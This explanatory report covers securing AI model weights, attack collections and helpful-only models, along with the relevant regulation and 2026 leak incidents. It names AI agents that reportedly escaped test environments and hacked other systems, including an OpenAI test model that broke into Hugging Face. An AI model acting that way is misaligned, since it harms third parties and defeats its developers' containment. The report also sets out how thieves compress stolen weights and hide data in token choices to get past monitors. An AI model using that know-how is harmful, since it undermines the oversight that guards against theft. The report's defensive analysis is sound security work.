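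Under the draft, a lab builds a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks that hold the weights and every system that needs to read them. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write or try out code interactively. Researchers and AI agents run their experiments in the wider isolated network instead. Hardware restricts how fast data can leave each enclave, so copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals.

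The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. All of them fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and the lab also interviews people at the top two levels and their references. Only people at the top level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times. Two people, one of them a top-level custodian, must authorise any operation on the weights. The lab rescreens custodians every 13 months, less often than the six months RAND recommends at SL3, though the draft adds intensive monitoring of what custodians do on the system.

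Thiergart and colleagues leave some large questions open. They doubt that a private company's vetting can catch a spy prepared by a capable state, and think labs may need government help. The chips aren't ready yet. Memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends partly on the computer's main processor, which an attacker might control. And if labs can move large amounts of data only on physical media, they may not be able to train one model across several sites. In her talk, Thiergart asked whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all. She also said that government clearances were too slow for the industry, and that strict government-style compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much.

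The draft applies to "covered models", those above a capability threshold that each lab sets. A helpful-only version of a covered model would presumably count, because it is at least as capable. A small model trained only to write jailbreaks might not count, and the draft places lower-risk models outside the enclaves, in the part of the network where less thoroughly checked code runs. A lab could cover such small models by setting a separate threshold for attack generators.

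The draft requires labs to hold all incoming data in a staging area and screen it for jailbreaks, which could be used against the lab's own AI systems. A red team that collects jailbreaks to train classifiers would set off this filter every time and need human reviewers to let its material through. The draft counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, but mainly because a rival could use them to imitate the model. It has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, though later versions are expected to address them.

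### Attack collections and RAND's insight levels

Limits on outgoing data work for weights because weights are enormous, but the secrets covered in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights may be only a few lines long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights and most of the rest carried over from the work on weights.

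The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five categories of attacker. A lab adds these measures to the ones it already has for weights:

- **ISL1** adds only a few basics, such as keeping internal test versions of AI systems private.
- **ISL2** limits sensitive research to the teams that need it, bans sending it over insecure channels and sets a formal exit procedure for people who leave.
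- **ISL3** creates formal compartments with lists of members and code words. It bans personal devices and removable storage for AI research, and brings in software that flags unusual behaviour by individual users.
- **ISL4** encrypts each compartment separately and requires two people for access to the most sensitive insights. It also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own machines. The lab plants false details in documents to help trace leaks.
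- **ISL5** keeps anyone from belonging to more than one of the top compartments. It bans remote work on insights and includes living quarters on site.

The reasons Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for treating insights differently from weights also apply to attacks, although they don't discuss collections of attacks and their definition leaves out raw datasets. They name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can detect it.

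A jailbreak may be a few paragraphs long, and the idea behind it, such as the kind of disguise a classifier fails to recognise, may fit in a sentence. An employee who leaves can easily remember that idea, and the lab can't take it back. Thiergart says algorithmic secrets are much harder to secure than weights because they can be "just a couple lines of code", and the same is true of many attacks. Red-teamers and the people who train classifiers need to know about these weaknesses, and outside evaluators may too. What they learn ends up in datasets, test logs, bug reports and chat messages. Outsiders can also discover the same weakness by probing the public product, so secrecy may only give the lab time to fix it.

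Attacks need more protection than insights in one respect, because even an amateur can use a working jailbreak, while a stolen training method is of little use to someone without chips, data and engineers. The study allows a company to choose different security levels for its weights and its insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Under that arrangement, a lab that treated its jailbreak notes as ordinary research would protect them only at level 2, even though they are the asset that the least skilled attackers could use most easily.

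A lab can still store the full collection of attacks centrally, as it does with weights. ISL3 seems the best fit for the people and documents around that collection, because it is the first level designed with insiders in mind and still lets people work normally. The strictest rules would hinder defensive work. For example, people train classifiers by studying attacks, but under ISL5 nobody could work on both if they were in separate top compartments.

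### What the EU requires

RAND's levels and the SL5 draft are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Its Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't define "adequate", but the Act's preamble mentions accidental leaks and theft, and suggests securing weights and datasets, which could include a collection of attacks.

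The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Companies can follow the Code or show compliance in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and Meta refused.

The Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to protect a model throughout its lifecycle, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. Each company sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, roughly RAND's OC3. Companies must also consider other attackers they expect, but the Code doesn't explicitly require them to defend against states.

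ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders among the expected measures. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, is more specific, saying that signatories of the Code encrypt unreleased weights, limit unmonitored internal access to them, and take steps against insider threats. These steps include background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. Like RAND's limits, the Code's access rules apply to the weights, so a contractor who can only send prompts may not need a check.

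The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for ordinary models, since a thief could download something better. It works less well for a worst-case model, which may be weaker overall than the best open model but better at the dangerous subject it was trained on. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities count. If the comparison is based on general ability, a company could stop protecting a specialised bioweapons or hacking model that was still worth stealing, without breaching the Code.

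Other parts of the Code encourage companies to create and use safeguard-reduced models. Before selling a model, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these companies. In it, the company compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited", meaning tested to bring out everything it can do. For a model that refuses dangerous requests, this requires removing or bypassing the refusals.

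The report also has to describe the versions of the model that the company sells or uses, including differences in how it has reduced their risks. That wording could cover a helpful-only version that only employees use, and it is the closest these European rules come to requiring a company to disclose one. The company must also describe the access it gave to internal and outside evaluators, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Some of those samples could be dangerous, so the AI Office would need to protect them.

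### Whether the EU's research exemption covers internal testing

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company puts it on the market. *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, an article by the bug bounty company HackerOne, notes the corresponding exception for models used only for research or testing before release. If this exception is read broadly, a company has no duty under the Act to secure a helpful-only model it never sells.

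This question became urgent after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) said the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the exemption put such testing outside the law's scope. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

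The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that a company builds only for research and never sells in any form, and much weaker for a safeguard-reduced version of a product already on sale. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after the model goes on sale. On that view, if Anthropic sells a Claude model in Europe, a helpful-only version of it is a stage or branch of a regulated model. Running the released weights with the classifiers switched off is an even clearer case, because the model is the same.

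The Act's preamble supports both sides. It leaves out models used solely for research and prototyping before they go on the market, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The exemption itself doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks another company's systems doesn't fit that definition well, so the exclusion doesn't clearly settle such a case.

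The Commission's better argument is probably the security duty. A company that sells a model has to protect it throughout its lifecycle, including any test versions. If the Commission lost on this point, the law would require strong security for the version with safeguards but none for the test version without them. The investigations could settle this, unless the companies make changes voluntarily and the cases close without a ruling.

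### State and federal law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's default threshold. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

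SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company never releases. The company's framework must cover its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", so it covers insiders too. It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company must send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. Lending a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a company needn't publish a transparency report each time it gives testers a helpful-only version. The framework must still cover that version's weights because they remain unreleased.

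SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by publishing modest plans and carrying them out. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose a helpful-only model to a foreign government and have no duty to report it under that heading. The security clause doesn't cover an insider who misuses query access without moving any weights, although the clause on internal use might apply if the possible harm were catastrophic. The law does bar companies from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers. Small attack generators are the most likely to fall outside the law, because a model trained from scratch only to generate attacks would use far less compute than the law's threshold.

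SB 53 and the EU Code overlap enough that a company can write one framework document for both. METR (2025) sorted the parts of such a framework by whether they come from the EU Code, from SB 53, or from neither. A company following only SB 53 must describe its protection against insiders, whereas a signatory of the Code must put specific protections in place or justify alternatives.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Its final version follows California's approach and applies to large developers of frontier models. The framework it requires also covers unreleased weights and threats from inside the company. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up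 to $3 million for later ones.

Federal law does more to punish the theft of model weights than to make labs prevent it. An employee who steals weights can go to prison under trade secret law. That law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, which gives companies some reason to secure their models, but it doesn't specify which measures to take. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the largest models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which puts the California and New York duties at some risk.

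## Calculations and experiments on stopping weight theft

Egress limits work because model weights are huge and the outputs users need are small. Even a thief who controls a lab's servers can only extract the weights slowly, and the number of days this takes equals their compressed size divided by the daily limit.

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). If the lab limits outgoing data to 100 GB a day, a thief needs 10 days to copy the model. A thief who first compresses the weights tenfold needs one day, which gives a security team much less time to notice. The protection therefore depends on how low the lab can set the limit and how much the thief can compress the model.

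### How low the limit can go

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out that a lab can't set the upload limit below the amount of data its customers need. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued early on, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), that this amount might be small enough for a limit to work. He reasoned that a company expecting its best model to write vastly more text than it had read in training would do better to spend more on training. He concluded that the best model's lifetime output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself, and might be about the same size. The argument is weaker for cheaper models, which companies build to produce far more text relative to their size.

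An upload limit a few orders of magnitude larger than the model's weights would still let a thief send out hundreds of copies, so Greenblatt also looked for ways to send less data. Prompts, rejected drafts and most of the model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside the data centre. The lab can also compress the answers using a weaker model whose theft it could tolerate, with one copy inside the protected network and another outside. Both copies make the same predictions about the next word, so the protected network only has to send enough information to correct them.

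*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) found that this kind of compression shrank answers to 7.3% of their original size, or to 6.3% when the system wrote ten candidates and sent the most compressible. Asking the model for a concise rewrite reduced this to 3.4%, though the user then gets a different text. At 7.3%, a service that had needed 100 GB a day could run on 7.3 GB, so copying the 1 TB model at that rate would take 137 days instead of 10.

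Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that upload limits could, at low cost, force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He noted that he isn't a security expert. Besides the limit itself, his design requires a data centre with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and several independent meters on the outgoing cable.

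### How far a thief can shrink a model

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further a thief could therefore compress a model. They compressed two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, retrained them briefly, and compared their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%.

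| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The retraining used about 1 billion tokens (word fragments), roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

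The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, which may explain some of the gap. Brown and colleagues suggest that bigger models may be easier to compress, and that 160-fold might be possible for Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. But they measured only how much that model's compressed weights differed from the originals, not whether it still worked. So the well-supported figure is about 14-fold, for one very small model. A general-knowledge test also can't establish whether a worst-case model would keep the biology or hacking skills that its developer had added.

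To estimate how much compression helps a thief, Brown and colleagues modelled an attack on a system like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. Their thief has already taken over the servers but can't physically remove a drive. He controls 200,000 customer accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, stealing the full model would take 6,000 days by their formula, and stealing a copy compressed 32-fold would take 188. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the times drop to 118 days and under four. These figures favour the thief because a 32-fold reduction exceeds any in the table.

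Even so, a lab should base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful. Under RAND's example SL4 limit of 5% of the weights' size per year, a thief would need 20 years to take the uncompressed weights but only 17 months to take a copy compressed 14-fold. Under RAND's SL5 cap of 50 GB a month, a thief could take a trillion-parameter model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter in just under three months. A lab would also have to tighten its limits as compression improves.

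Limits on outgoing data suit internal models better than public ones because internal models have so few users. Ten pages of text come to about 30 kilobytes (kB), so 50 testers who each read that much in a day need 1.5 megabytes (MB). At 1.5 MB a day, copying out the 1 TB model would take more than 1,800 years, and copying out a version a tenth of the size would take more than 180. Automated red-teaming produces far more text, but that text doesn't have to leave the protected network, because the lab can train classifiers on it there. These estimates don't apply if a researcher keeps a copy of the weights somewhere the limit doesn't cover.

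Brown and colleagues also tested three ways to make the weights themselves harder to steal or easier to trace:

- Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress.
- Regularly scrambling the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, was only a partial obstacle. An attacker could undo the scrambling for a single layer cheaply, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.
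- A hidden watermark recording when and where a copy was made took a tenth of a second to add to one layer and survived further training. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

The watermark can't prevent a theft, but it could show which of a lab's many internal copies had leaked, and so who had access to it.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who has taken over a server can hide stolen data in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to pick one. The thief can replace these random choices with ones that encode pieces of the weights. The answers still read normally, and an accomplice with a customer account collects and decodes them.

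*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove most of a server's freedom to hide data in its choice of tokens. The lab records each prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that determines all the server's random choices. A separate, trusted server runs the same model on the same prompt with the same seed and checks whether it would have picked the same tokens. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computation than generating the answer again. It can also check just a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

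Even servers that haven't been tampered with don't always produce the same tokens, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. When two tokens are almost tied, either may be chosen. This happened at about 2% of tokens, and a careful thief can hide data only in those. Rinberg and colleagues tested open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check left less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity available for hidden data and slowed a thief down more than 200-fold. If a 1 TB model sends out about 1 TB of data each day, stealing it would take more than 200 days instead of one. A real thief would probably take longer, because the calculation assumes the thief can use every choice the check would accept.

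False alarms are a bigger problem. Rinberg and colleagues' abstract puts the rate below 1%, which would mean up to five wrongly flagged tokens in a 500-token answer. A later passage gives 0.01%, or about one wrongly flagged token in every 20 such answers. They left each lab to decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm.

A year later, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classes as dangerous. Over runs of 250 answers, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs. It also missed every run of an attack in which the thief couldn't see the seed, because the thief used only likely tokens, which the method never classes as dangerous.

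Their replacement builds up evidence over many answers. They first measure how often an honest answer contains a mismatch where the two leading tokens were not close to a tie, and take a cautious upper estimate, *q*. A score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets λ, the weight it gives to the new evidence, using earlier answers only. On honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing as much again for errors in estimating *q* keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 1%. In practice, the monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a close tie.

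This method caught a thief who did not know the seed in every run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can confine the changes to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every run that hid about 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token, because honest mismatches vary more on that model.

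At a leak rate of 0.03 bits per token, stealing 1 TB would take more than 260 trillion tokens. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers, and the key to an encrypted weight file may be as valuable as the file. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks can still carry small secrets.

The method also relies on people the lab trusts. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking server is honest, the logs are complete, and the thief can't choose the seeds or predict which answers the lab will check. An insider who runs the logging system could break two of those assumptions. The researchers suggest using several checking servers run by separate teams, which would force the insider to find accomplices. Their analysis leaves out physical theft and leaks through side channels such as message timing.

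### Confidential computing and secure weight hardware

Confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, protects weights while a chip is using them, which ordinary encryption doesn't do. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on current equipment. The main processor puts the program in an encrypted area of memory, and the machine's operating system never holds the keys. The AI chip extends that protection to its own memory, and the hardware encrypts the links between chips. Before the chip releases its keys, it has to prove to a remote computer, through a process called attestation, that the hardware and software are what the owner expects.

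Speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid encrypting the link between the processor and the AI chip. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this encryption slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

The main change for trusted insiders is that administrators at the lab or its cloud provider can no longer read the weights from memory just because they run the machines. But an engineer who can get code approved for the protected area may still be able to take the weights, since attestation shows which code is running but not whether it is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could even combine individually approved operations to extract data. They add that commercial chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

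In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that most work on confidential computing covers running finished models, although training involves equally sensitive files. This gap matters especially for safeguard-reduced models, such as helpful-only or worst-case models, because their weights may be less protected while researchers train them than when the finished models are run.

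Gekker and colleagues also describe a proposed device called a secure weight module, a single tamper-resistant unit that would store the weights and do all the computing itself. It would replace the dozens of components that confidential computing relies on today. An attacker who compromises any one of those components may be able to reach the weights. The module would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, mainly to run the model. In one proposed design, the lab writes the weights into the chip once, and the chip has no circuit that could send them back out.

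The full module is probably several years away. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone, and want the finished device to run less than 10% slower than ordinary hardware. Even then, whoever creates or loads the weights could keep a copy, and someone has to control the encryption keys. The module also would not stop someone with query access from distilling the model, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem.

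### Small files and ordinary queries

Thiergart and colleagues say that egress limits depend on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a lab needs other controls where it isn't. Some attack generators don't meet this condition, because a lab can build one by training an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts how the base model behaves, while leaving most of the base model's weights unchanged.

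Suppose one of the model's weight matrices has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. A common type of adapter leaves this matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, where 16 is the adapter's rank. The two thin matrices hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original. If the lab adapts 500 matrices of this size and stores each number in two bytes, the whole adapter takes up 262 MB. At 100 GB a day, a thief could transfer it out in under four minutes.

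An adapter is useless without its base model. A thief who steals an adapter for a public model can download the base and have a complete attack generator. If the base is the lab's own closed model, the thief has to steal that too, which is harder because it is much larger. A lab that worries about theft therefore has a reason to build its attack generators on closed models, or to protect adapters for public models as carefully as full weights. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* warns that a poisoned model uploaded to Google's Vertex AI cloud service could be used to steal a customer's other models and adapters.

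Collections of attacks are smaller still. Ten thousand prompts of 2 kB each come to 20 MB, which takes 17 seconds to send at 100 GB a day. Even under the limit of 1.5 MB a day for 50 testers, at which copying out the full model would take centuries, the whole collection could leave in two weeks. It would be better to keep most of this text inside the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing outputs there and sending out only totals or other essential information. A dangerous-capability test could then report a score without releasing the exploit code, although anyone who has to read the code would still need access to it.

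None of these tools prevents misuse through query access. Greenblatt acknowledged that intruders could leave the weights in place and run the model without monitoring in the hacked data centre. An employee with a valid login doesn't need to hack anything. If a helpful-only model writes an exploit on request, the output passes the recomputation check because it matches what the model would be expected to write.

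Confidential computing could make this misuse harder to notice because it hides prompts and answers from the people who run the machines. Gekker and colleagues list the lack of monitoring tools that work inside these protected areas as one obstacle to wider use. A lab that protects a helpful-only model this way would have to build query logging into the approved code and make sure that the model's users can't switch it off.

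## Reported cases of leaks, contractor access and employee theft

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks without Anthropic's permission. One of them had a valid login from contract work, and the group guessed where the model was. Nobody has reported that they took the weights or any other files. An egress limit would not have stopped them, because they only sent prompts and read the answers.

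### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. In testing, it found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). It also wrote exploits, including one that chained four flaws to escape the layers that normally confine a web page. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for ways to take control of a computer remotely and had working exploits by the next morning.

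Because attackers could have used the same abilities, Anthropic kept the model off general sale and offered it to defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations received access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and fix 271 flaws.

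Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the unauthorised access on 21 April, citing documents and one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. That person said the group had got in on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

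Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes at length from Bloomberg's report on how the group gained access. The group meets in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to hunt for information about unreleased models. It uses bots to search GitHub, where programmers share code, and other sites for details that AI companies have left exposed. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps several leading developers train their models, had recently revealed the format Anthropic used for its models' online locations. The group used that format to make an educated guess about where to find Mythos.

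Bloomberg's source also had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that Bloomberg didn't name. The group probably needed both the address and the login, since an outsider with only the address should have met a login page. If the account worked on a model its holder wasn't assigned to test, either Anthropic or the vendor was granting access too broadly. Limiting each account to a named list of models would probably have stopped the group, and it is much cheaper than any measure in RAND's upper security levels.

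The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models and had no plans to cause harm. The group had avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites instead, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice. Monitoring for dangerous requests would therefore have found little. To catch this group, Anthropic or the vendor would have had to check who was using the model, for instance by comparing each account's activity with its holder's assigned work.

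### What Anthropic confirmed

An Anthropic spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment, according to Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic uses a small number of such vendors to help develop its models. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had so far detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

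Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and roughly where the problem was. It didn't confirm the launch-day access, the guessed address or the harmless prompts, and other outlets took those details from Bloomberg. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model in April, but much weaker evidence of what the group did with it over two weeks. Someone whose own login was involved also has a reason to describe the use as innocent. Anthropic could check that description if it or the vendor had kept full records of the prompts.

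It is also unclear when the access ended. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a Bloomberg report that the group could still get in. In June, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *China may have accessed Mythos* that the group reportedly had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut it off. He gave no source for this and cited no findings from Anthropic's investigation. Two weeks is also exactly the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's article, so the figure may only reflect how long the story took to come out. Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests that it may have learned of the problem from journalists rather than its own monitoring.

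Mythos Preview was a restricted product rather than an internal test model, but Bloomberg's source said the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models, which may have included internal ones. None of the coverage identifies these models or describes their safeguards. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators helpful-only models, which lack harmlessness training, so a contractor's login could in principle give access to one. That would be a more serious breach than the reported one.

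David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies had access. He also concluded that if a Discord group could reach the model, China already had. His argument about the number of users is stronger than his argument about China, because every added user is another person who might share a login. The Discord group had a member with an evaluation account, so its success doesn't establish that anyone else got in, although a capable state would be better placed than hobbyists to recruit someone with an account.

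### Suspicions about China

Two months later, on 12 June, the Trump administration told Anthropic to limit Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, to US citizens, which would have shut out even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, but has since released newer versions. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew.

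Neither side publicly supported that account. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the restrictions. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, didn't mention China and said the reason for the restrictions was that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak of Fable 5.

*Wired* later offered a possible explanation, which The Decoder summarised in *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, had been using Mythos as a Glasswing partner, and US officials were worried about its alleged links to China. The White House told Anthropic to end the company's access, and Anthropic did so at once. SK Telecom denied any such links, but its parent group has large business interests in China, and until 2009 it held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom.

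If SK Telecom was the "China-linked group", Anthropic had approved it as a customer, and the dispute was over that decision. A rule against unauthorised access wouldn't help in such a case.

Albergotti also raised the possibility that China could copy Mythos by distillation, which requires a large number of the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A lab has a fair chance of noticing if a partner or contractor uses a model on that scale.

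### A leaked key and a route through business software

An employee can also open an internal model to outsiders by accident. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that someone at Elon Musk's company xAI had published a private key on GitHub. Anyone who found it could have sent prompts to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and models apparently built for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked credentials, had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked at the end of April. GitGuardian then contacted xAI's security team, and the code containing the key soon disappeared from GitHub.

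This leak happened without a recruiter, a contractor or guesswork. It lasted longer than the Mythos access reportedly did, and the warning went to the person who had made the mistake rather than to a team responsible for acting on it. If the key had expired after a day, anyone who found it a week later could not have used it.

In October 2026, outside researchers from a group called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and Slack messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the route the same day (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026).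 It also said that nobody had reached the model weights, its source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

The separation between office systems and model systems apparently held. The office data would still have been useful to a spy, because pay records can help a recruiter choose whom to approach and staff may discuss unfixed jailbreaks in chat. There is no report that the messages Cathedral saw contained any such jailbreaks.

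The most serious incident of 2026 was an attack by a model rather than the leak or theft of one. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as described in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

### Weights that leaked after developers shared them

In the two best-known leaks of weights, the developer had already given copies to people outside the company. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to academics and other researchers, whose applications it considered case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall the files people had already downloaded. The person responsible has never been publicly identified.

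Within about another week, programmers had a small version of LLaMA running on an ordinary laptop. The models were weak by current standards and needed further training to work well as assistants. Still, this happened so quickly that it's risky to assume amateurs can't use stolen weights. An amateur may not be able to run a very large model, but once the files are public, other people will work on making the model smaller and easier to use.

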